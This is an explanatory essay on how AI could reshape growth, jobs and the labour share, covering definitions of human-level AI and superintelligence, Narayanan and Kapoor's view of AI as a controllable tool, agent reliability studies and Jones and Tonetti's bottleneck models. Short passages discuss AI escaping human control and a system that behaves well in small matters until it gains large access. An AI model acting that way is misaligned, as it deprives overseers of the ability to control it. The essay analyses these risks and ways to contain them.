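# Human-level or superintelligent AI: how the difference changes economic forecasts, and why some expect people to stay in charge

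## What forecasters mean by human-level AI, superintelligence and being in charge

Economists, AI researchers and governments publish widely differing forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth, jobs and incomes. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy while remaining a tool that people and organisations control. Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, and predict an economy in which human work, and perhaps human decisions, will matter little. Much of this is real disagreement about machines and markets, but some of it arises because forecasters use the same word for different things.

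A recent speech by Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), illustrates the problem with terminology. In *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), delivered to a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, he spoke throughout of "super intelligence" and described three ways it might affect the economy. In the best scenario, workers and owners of capital share broadly in the gains from higher productivity, growth "rises persistently above its long-run average" and the country "stays close to full employment" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In another, automation raises both growth and unemployment. In the third, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows (both summarised in Asianet Newsable, *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US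 Economy*). Warsh called all three illustrations, not forecasts.

Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, points out that Warsh was using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because President Trump prefers the term. Someone who took it in its usual sense would wrongly conclude that the Fed is planning for machines far beyond human ability and thinks that nearly everyone might keep a job alongside them. On 29 September 2026 Trump had signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new name. The order's definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reprints, covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. That means any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions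 for objectives that people have defined.

The grander word doesn't signal a more extreme forecast either. In February another Fed official, Governor Michael Barr, gave a speech with a plainer title, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). Barr also offered three scenarios, one of which had a giant population of "unemployable" workers, according to *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (Gioino, 2026).

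### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the literature, is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people, and groups of people, at nearly all cognitive work. The comparison with groups matters because a system that outperforms any single engineer may still do worse than an engineering firm.

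Authors draw both lines in different places. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, defines AGI as AI that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This is a much weaker requirement than doing all such work. If the rest of the economy cannot do without the remaining work, the two definitions describe very different economies.

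The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) defines AGI as the ability to do all useful work. The paper lists every kind of useful work and uses α for the amount of compute (computing capacity, in operations per second) needed to replicate one person doing each task. If nobody knows how to automate a task, its α is infinite. AGI has arrived once α is finite for every task, meaning there is a known way to turn compute into any useful work. The list includes physical work, on the premise that computers can control the necessary machines. It also includes a therapist's work, which Restrepo gives a high but finite α by assuming that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. That assumption would fail for a patient who wants a human being, however good the machine.

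Knowing how to automate work does not guarantee having enough compute to do it. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the computers in the economy. If replicating a worker took as much compute as a brain, those computers could replace between a thousand and a hundred thousand people. The estimate for the computers dates from 2023 and is surely too low now, but a hundredfold increase would still replace ten million people at most. Many tasks need far less compute than a brain uses, so this calculation illustrates the constraint rather than estimating how many workers could be replaced. Restrepo therefore distinguishes between work that AGI makes it feasible to automate and work that is worth automating.

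In a footnote, Restrepo also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, defining the latter as AGI that recursively improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. The definition therefore covers how AI reaches that level of ability as well as the level itself. A system that human engineers raised to the same level over fifty years would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense but not in Restrepo's.

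As of late 2026, AI matches or exceeds human performance in many domains, according to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a November paper that models how firms combine people and AI. People and AI both have jagged abilities, meaning they are strong at one task and weak at another. Copies of a model overlap in their weak spots, whereas people's weak spots differ, so a well-sorted human team can outcompete AI that is more competent. The paper rates current models as still fairly poor at coordinating, and uses this to help explain why rapid gains in ability have so far changed the economy relatively little. AI has also moved into routine public services. The US government's new portal, America.gov, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about federal services, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports plans to add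 passport renewal and Medicare enrolment. Whether all this already amounts to AGI is debatable under RAND's "most economically valuable work" standard, but it doesn't meet Restrepo's definition, since coordinating is useful work too.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the argument over whether the label "AGI" applies a distraction. That seems fair for today's systems, since the label doesn't change what they can do. But the definition matters for forecasts because it determines which event the forecaster is trying to date. In one survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. Clearer definitions won't resolve every disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training,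 in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How capable AI becomes, and who directs it

The definitions so far concern what AI can do. Who decides what it does is a separate question, but some definitions assume an answer to it. *Organizing Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, a common choice that goes back to Legg and Hutter (2007). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under that definition, what Stalin achieved through his army and secret police counts as part of his intelligence. Applied to machines, the definition implies that a superintelligence will prevail wherever its goals conflict with people's. That may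 turn out to be true, but it needs an argument. US law makes the opposite mistake, because a system that works for "human-defined objectives" has people directing it by definition.

Keeping the two questions apart gives four combinations.

| | People direct the AI | AI directs |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI** | Firms use AI as they use staff: people set the work and check it | Firms hand pricing, hiring and spending to systems no better than a good manager, because they are cheap and quick, and stop checking |
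| **Superintelligence** | AI out-thinks every expert, and people still choose its goals and can stop it | AI makes the decisions that matter, and people cannot in practice overrule it |

The top right corner, where people lose control of an economy without anyone building a superintelligence, gets the least attention. This can happen if people delegate work to AI and then forget how to do it themselves.

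The bottom left corner is for forecasts in which AI has superhuman ability and people stay in charge. Warsh suggests this combination at one point in his speech, when he says, "Machines that can amass or even exceed human knowledge are still machines," and "humans must be the deciders". The word "must" makes this a demand rather than a forecast, so someone who expects AI to take over could agree with all of it.

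Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* gives a reason to think that a machine could have great ability without having control. Its example is a poor city that needs a new water system. Engineers already know what a good one looks like, but residents won't pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand all these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them. The example is persuasive for a machine that only gives advice. But some cities did get new water systems, because somebody bargained, compensated the losers and enforced the law, and a government could give a machine the budget and authority to do the same. The machine's power would then depend on what people had handed over to it and whether they could take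 it back.

### Owner, manager, regulator

Being "in charge" can mean owning the assets and receiving their income, making the daily decisions, or holding the final authority to set rules or stop the business. In an accounting firm, for example, the owner holds the shares and takes the profit. The manager decides each day which clients to accept, who works on what, and how much to charge. A regulator outside the firm sets the rules for audits and can withdraw its licence.

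If AI takes over the bookkeeping, then the tax returns, then the manager's job, the owner may grow richer while having no idea why the firm dropped its oldest client. The regulator still has the legal power to close the firm. How much that power matters depends on whether its inspectors can follow the audits, and whether it would dare to use the power if every firm in the country ran on the same system. The thirty staff were never in charge in any of the three senses. They could all lose their jobs while people still owned and regulated the firm, or they could all keep their jobs and take daily instructions from an AI manager.

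A forecast that people will stay in charge is therefore compatible with mass unemployment, just as a forecast that AI will run things is compatible with full employment. Warsh's scenario of shared gains is about the owner and the staff. The line about humans as deciders is about the manager or the regulator, and Warsh did not specify which. To understand what a forecast implies, a reader needs to know who holds each of the three roles and what happens to the staff.

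### Tasks, labour share and substitution

Economists usually approach the staff's prospects through a task model of production. It treats output as the result of many tasks, each of which people or machines might do. Laundry, for example, consists of sorting, washing, drying, ironing and folding, and the washing machine took over one of these and left the rest. Since a job is a bundle of tasks, a machine can change a job a great deal without abolishing it. Restrepo writes the amount of work $X$ done on a given task as

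$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the compute that the economy assigns to the task, and α is the compute it takes to replicate one worker. When α is infinite the second term vanishes and only people can do the task. Total output then depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work together.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to owners of capital. Suppose a hair salon has $100,000 left in a year after paying its suppliers, and the hairdressers get $70,000 of it. The labour share is 70%. If that income later doubles to $200,000 and the hairdressers' pay rises to $80,000, they are better off, but the labour share has fallen to 40%. A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to mean falling wages, though forecasts of one are often quoted as forecasts of the other. In Restrepo's model, the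 labour share tends to zero while wages stay positive, and this result doesn't require superintelligence.

The effect of cheap machines on the labour share depends largely on how easily machines can replace workers. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because people switch from butter to margarine when margarine gets cheaper. Left and right shoes are complements, so a glut of left shoes makes right shoes more valuable. Economists measure substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. Inputs are gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

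The dividing line is 1 because a fall in the price of machine work shifts income away from human workers when the elasticity is above 1 and toward them when it is below 1. For example, a firm spends half its budget on machine work and half on human work, and then the price of machine work halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, the firm uses four times as much machine work per hour of human work, and the human share of its spending falls from a half to a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, and the human share rises to about 59%. At exactly 1, the human share stays at a half.

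Substitutability affects growth as well as pay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) with showing that AI's effect on growth depends on substitutability, on how an economy produces new ideas, and on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a task that limits total output when it does not expand along with other tasks.

AI can be a substitute for people within one task and a complement to people doing another. Restrepo's equation adds the work of people and compute together, so the two are perfect substitutes within any task that computers can do, but different tasks may still be complements. At the accounting firm, software can replace a bookkeeper entirely, but a client who needs an audit has little use for tidy books without a signed opinion on them. As bookkeeping gets cheaper, more of the fee goes to whoever can sign. That will be a person for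 as long as no machine can do the work behind the signature, or the regulator won't accept a machine's signature.

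## The view that AI stays a tool and people's work becomes directing it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect machines to do more and more of the work in many jobs, while people tell the machines what to do, check the results and take responsibility for them. These jobs would become more like that of an accountant who signs an audit. Narayanan and Kapoor made this forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

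Some readers have been misled by the word "normal" in the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject the idea of AI as akin to a separate species, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In their view AI is a tool, and they both forecast that people can keep it under control and recommend that they do.

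### Why better models change the economy slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often with changes to organisations and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck for the World Bank that shares the essay's title, Narayanan uses a slightly different set of four stages and describes how progress is measured in each and what slows it.

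| Stage | Example from software | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Code editors with AI built in | Trials with working professionals | Models that pass tests still fail unpredictably in use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
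| Adaptation | Software that fits each person or team | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Their main historical example is electrification, as the economic historian Paul David described it. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power, left everything else alone, and gained little. But electricity can be delivered wherever a machine needs it, and the gains came once owners had rearranged the whole factory around the production line. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, and they could only find out what worked by experiment. The benefits showed up in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

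Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. But the health software company Epic tried a more complex model to warn hospitals of sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

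Errors also limit how fast AI can learn on the job. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because the practice happened on real roads, where companies could expand it only as far as safety allowed.

The forty-year lag comes from one technology, though, and electrification required a lot of building and wiring, whereas AI reaches anyone with a browser. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI capabilities now reach users at once, and say this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Reorganisation is still slow, as it was in the factories. But they don't dwell on a weakness in the analogy, which is that AI can help with reorganisation in ways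 electric motors couldn't, by drafting new procedures, training staff and writing the software that connects old systems to new ones.

### Limiting the power of AI systems

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety also concerns deployment. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Some people fear that greater capability will give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and that with enough power they will escape human control. People could prevent this either by keeping more capable systems from gaining that power or by keeping powerful systems under control.

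People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can keep a sufficiently capable system from acquiring power. They therefore concentrate on alignment, which here means making sure a powerful system doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting the power that capable systems get. For example, a program that can prepare a company's payments has the capability to empty the company's bank account, but it lacks the power to do so if it has no access to the account.

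One reason for their preference is that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email might be marketing or part of a fraud, depending on what the sender does with it. A model could judge better if it knew much more about the user, but that would require access to private data, and a basic rule of computer security is to give each system only the access its task requires.

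Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend a system's access gradually, as it proves itself. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. Gradual access works for a clumsy system but is less reassuring for one that behaves well in small matters until it has access to large ones. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts controls of this kind for systems near human level but doubts that they would hold against much more capable ones.

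The controls are familiar from other industries. Auditors assess a system before its release and periodically afterwards, monitors watch it in operation, and fail-safes return it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that would cancel most of the benefit of automation. The person would then either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

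### Jobs as supervision and specification

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this auditing and monitoring will take up a growing share of human work. They compare the change to the Industrial Revolution. Before it, most jobs consisted of manual labour. Machines took over one manual task after another, and factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns, as well as doing the tasks that still need human judgement or dexterity.

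Cognitive work would change in the same way. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. In another comparison, rowers both moved and steered a boat, but once engines moved it, steering and navigation became specialised jobs.

Directing AI also involves specification, which means stating exactly what the machine should do. This takes much of the effort when a company hires an outside firm to write software. For example, the instruction "Send reminders to customers who are late" leaves unclear whether to include a customer who is disputing the bill. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specification and control.

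Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will be the main reason people keep control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also gives a counterexample, social media, where competition pushed companies toward feeds that relied more on recommendation algorithms despite the harms people attribute to them. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by how easily people can trace harm to a product. Car crashes are obvious, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to users. Where harm is hard to trace, they want regulation to make up for the weak market incentive.

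Another gap in the market argument is that it gives firms a reason to control their AI, but no reason to pay people to do it if something cheaper works as well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones among promising techniques. If those became good enough, a firm could satisfy its customers with very few human supervisors. Whether people kept the work would then depend on liability law, professional rules and what voters would accept, so the "should" in Narayanan and Kapoor's position matters here.

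### The 2026 keynote and the reliability figures

Narayanan restated the view in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. At the start of the transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. This is more guarded than the 2025 guide, in which the pair applied their thesis even to self-improving AI and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it arrived.

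Narayanan also argued that no advance in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles to automating work are outside the laboratory. Firms have to connect models to their existing systems, much professional knowledge exists only in people's heads, and regulations forbid some productive uses. Firms and governments can remove these obstacles over time, even if the models stop improving. Narayanan therefore thinks that existing AI could transform the economy, and expects this to take a couple of decades.

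The release of a stronger model therefore doesn't count against the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say so in the guide, and add that a disappointing model shouldn't persuade people of it either. Testing the theory would require watching what happens in workplaces. If whole industries reorganised around AI within three or four years, that would be strong evidence against it.

Narayanan's own group has measured one obstacle, reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The agents ran on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench has airline customer service tasks, such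 as changing bookings and issuing refunds, and the researchers used the 26 that others had checked for errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agent's software tools fail at random.

A success rate alone hides a difference that matters to an employer. Suppose two agents each get 70% of an accounting firm's 1,000 tax returns right. One always succeeds on the same 700 and always fails on the other 300. The other has a 70% chance on each return, every time. Rabanser and colleagues score this kind of consistency as

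$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task $t$. For the steady agent every $p_t$ is either 1 or 0, so $C$ is 1. For the erratic agent every $p_t$ is about 0.7 over many runs, so $C$ is only 0.16. The firm can give the steady agent the 700 returns it handles well and leave the rest to people. With the erratic agent, someone has to check all 1,000.

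The overall reliability score also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well their stated confidence matches their results. According to Narayanan's keynote, accuracy rose sharply over roughly 24 months of releases, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many still had trouble when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models were better at estimating how often they were right overall. A supervisor would most like to know which answers are wrong, but on GAIA the newer models had become no better at identifying them.

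These results fit the forecast that people's work will become directing AI, because an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work and still be a bad replacement for that person. But the evidence covers only two sets of tasks, each run with one software set-up, and companies have released stronger models since. The distinction between accuracy and reliability also matters less as accuracy rises. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score 0.96 for consistency, even though nobody could predict its remaining failures.

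Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a February 2026 post on the research, that agents need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% to work unsupervised in high-stakes settings. A firm that records 10,000 transactions a month would have 100 errors a month at 99%, ten at 99.9%, and about one every ten months at 99.999%. They note that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend they measured continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think each tenfold reduction in failures will be about as hard as the one before. If they are wrong, the technical reason for having a person supervise the agent could disappear well before the end of the decades they allow for reorganisation.

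### The dispute over how fast people adopt AI

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts buy software slowly, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. On this view, individuals bypass their institutions, and the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also thinks the average user matters little, because the most important adopters in its scenario are AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies have the skill and freedom to use their newest models immediately.

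Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool, or having tried it, doesn't show much about how heavily people use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Spread evenly over the workforce, that is 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The same study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. This implies that AI helped quite a lot while people were using it, but the total effect was small because they used it so little.

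The AI Futures Project responds that the time people spend using AI is a poor measure of its importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, for example, and a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. The Project also expects the time spent using AI to rise quickly.

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the 76% reported in a different survey. The two figures don't contradict each other, but they evidently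 depend a great deal on what counts as using AI for a medical decision.

Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. Hours of use help predict when AI will affect output and employment across the economy, but they are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. A minister who takes one important policy from a chatbot has handed over more control than a clerk who uses it all day to tidy up emails.

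More recent evidence comes from software engineering, where adoption has been unusually fast and few regulations slow it down. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code they wrote, but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that the team has tested and will answer for. They argue that AI has sped up the second layer, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the job. If a third of the work goes eight times as fast and the rest doesn't change, output rises by about 40%, roughly in line with the 30% increase in releases.

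The employment figures for 2026 also look more like gradual change than sudden replacement. New York State has asked companies since March 2025 whether AI played a part in their mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 2% had made large staff cuts because of AI they had put to use, while 21% had made them in anticipation of AI. But layoffs may be the wrong measure, since firms tend to respond to AI by hiring fewer people. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of US software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for five years, there would be about 14% fewer of these jobs than without AI.

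These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change in employment. They don't show whether individuals are bypassing their institutions, because official filings wouldn't record an employee quietly pasting a client's accounts into a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps. The one study they cite on careless use examined records that programmers volunteered. It found that code from largely unsupervised agents introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. That supports their claim that poor control is costly, but it also shows that some programmers use agents with little supervision anyway.

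### Military AI and the more distant future

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large exclusion, since militaries are one of the three groups whose adoption matters most to the AI Futures Project. The commercial pressure to avoid errors may not restrain militaries, because a government that fears losing a war might accept an error rate that would bankrupt a company.

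They also decline to predict what follows the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than today's. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial economy but futile to try to predict computers. They present their account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The forecast is therefore compatible with machines directing the economy later. It covers the next few decades, so it can help a student choose a career, but it offers little insight into whether people will be in charge in 2100.

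### The accounting firm

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will still own the accounting firm, manage it and regulate it. At first the manager gives each bookkeeper an AI agent and changes nothing else, like the factory owner who only replaced the steam engine. The agent enters the transactions and the bookkeeper checks every one, so the firm saves little time.

The larger gains come years later, when the firm reorganises. The agent does every client's books overnight and refers unusual cases to the staff. The staff find out what each client needs, limit what the agent can pay or file without permission, and check samples of its work. They would find plenty of mistakes if the agent resembled those that Rabanser and colleagues tested on customer service, whose most common safety violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An accountant still signs the audit and answers to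 the regulator for it. Some investors are already buying accounting firms to rebuild them around AI, although Narayanan and Kapoor say this may be hype.

The thirty employees would have more say over daily work than they do now, since each would be directing machines. Whether the firm would still employ all thirty depends on how much more work its clients would buy. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about programmers because people buy far more software when it gets cheaper. In farming, mechanisation eliminated most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. Accounting has some of both kinds of demand. A business needs only one annual tax return, however cheap it becomes, but it might well pay for a monthly forecast that it could never afford before. If clients want only the tax return, the firm won't need thirty people to supervise the software.

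## The view that the tasks machines cannot yet do keep people at the centre of the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because firms, laws and professional habits change slowly. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, gives a reason to expect a delay even if every firm adopted the newest AI at once. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and takes seriously the idea that AI and advanced robots could do every task people do. But he argues that until machines can do nearly all of these tasks, bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, will limit total output.

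The standard illustration of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines wouldn't have saved it. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, partly because a person still has to decide what to calculate. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Jones thinks AI may well raise it, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

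### What happens when some tasks become free

The length of the delay depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides for a January talk, write total output $Y$ as

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$, $a_i$ is a weight for its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.5, which makes the tasks complements. The inner exponent is then −1, and the formula simplifies to

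$$\frac{1}{Y} = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{Y_i}.$$

This works like adding up the stages of a journey. If a ten-hour trip consists of a five-hour flight and five hours of trains and queues, even an instantaneous flight would only halve the travel time.

Each task's share of total cost equals its share of the sum on the right. Suppose tasks with a combined cost share of $s$ become unlimited and everything else stays the same. Their terms fall to zero, the sum shrinks to $1-s$ of its old value, and output rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of about 1.02. Output would double if the share were 50% and rise by a factor of 20 if it were 95%.

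Most of the gains therefore come late. Making the first 1% of tasks free adds 1% to output. Once 95% are free, the next 1% raises the factor from 20 to 25, a gain of 25%. An economy could spend decades automating most of its work with only modest gains in output, and most of the increase would still be ahead.

These numbers are very sensitive to σ. For other values, the factor is $1/(1-s)$ raised to the power $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$.

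| Cost share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all cognitive work, if it earns half of labour income) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ were 1, being able to do even one task in unlimited amounts would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti have moved toward more cautious values of σ. Their full paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), released in March, uses 0.3, the mean in a review of studies that estimate how easily capital replaces labour.

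The example also holds the amount of work on the other tasks fixed, although in practice people whose tasks became free could move to them. If labour were the only input and everyone could do every task, freeing half the workforce would put twice as many people on the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, output would then rise fourfold instead of doubling.

### Why the remaining human tasks pay well

Before the change in this example, the people doing the other half of the tasks earn half of all income. Afterwards the unlimited tasks cost nothing, so all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks, and output has at least doubled. Their wage rises fourfold. If the displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, everyone earns this higher wage. If they can't, only the people already doing those tasks earn it, and the others earn nothing.

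Jones uses radiologists and Uber drivers to show how this might affect particular jobs. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and Jones suggests that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay. An Uber driver's job is almost entirely driving, so a self-driving car leaves the driver with no scarce task to be paid for.

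Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income going to information technology reached about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power, but its price has fallen so fast that they spend a smaller share of their income on it, as the model predicts when σ is below 1. In a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones cited this history as a reason to doubt that AI's owners will end up with all the income. This is a good precedent for AI that still needs a person to work with it. But computers needed people to operate them for most of those years, so the figures can't show how income would be divided once machines replaced the operators too.

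### A model of past and future automation

Jones and Tonetti fit a model to US growth since 1950 to estimate how long the delay might last. In the model, a machine takes over a task when it becomes cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at that moment, so the gains come only afterwards, as machines improve much faster than people.

The model requires data on which tasks machines did in each decade, but no official statistics record this. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a typical task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.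 If machines had continued to do only their 1950 tasks, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

They call the measurement "heroic", and their result is sensitive to it. In their robustness check, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation cuts the minimum advantage of machines in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To forecast growth, they add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model once assuming that machines keep improving as they have in private business, and once assuming that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. They consider three long-run cases at each speed.

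| Case | Tasks left for people | Growth in the long run | Capital share | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None after a certain date | Explodes | Rises to 100% | Falls to zero |
| Incomplete automation | About 3%, permanently | Speeds up for decades, then falls toward 0.5% a year | Falls to zero | Rises to 100% |
| Nearly complete automation | Fewer and fewer, but always some | Rises slowly toward 19% a year, or explodes at the computer industry's pace | Stays a little above a third | Stays a little below two thirds |

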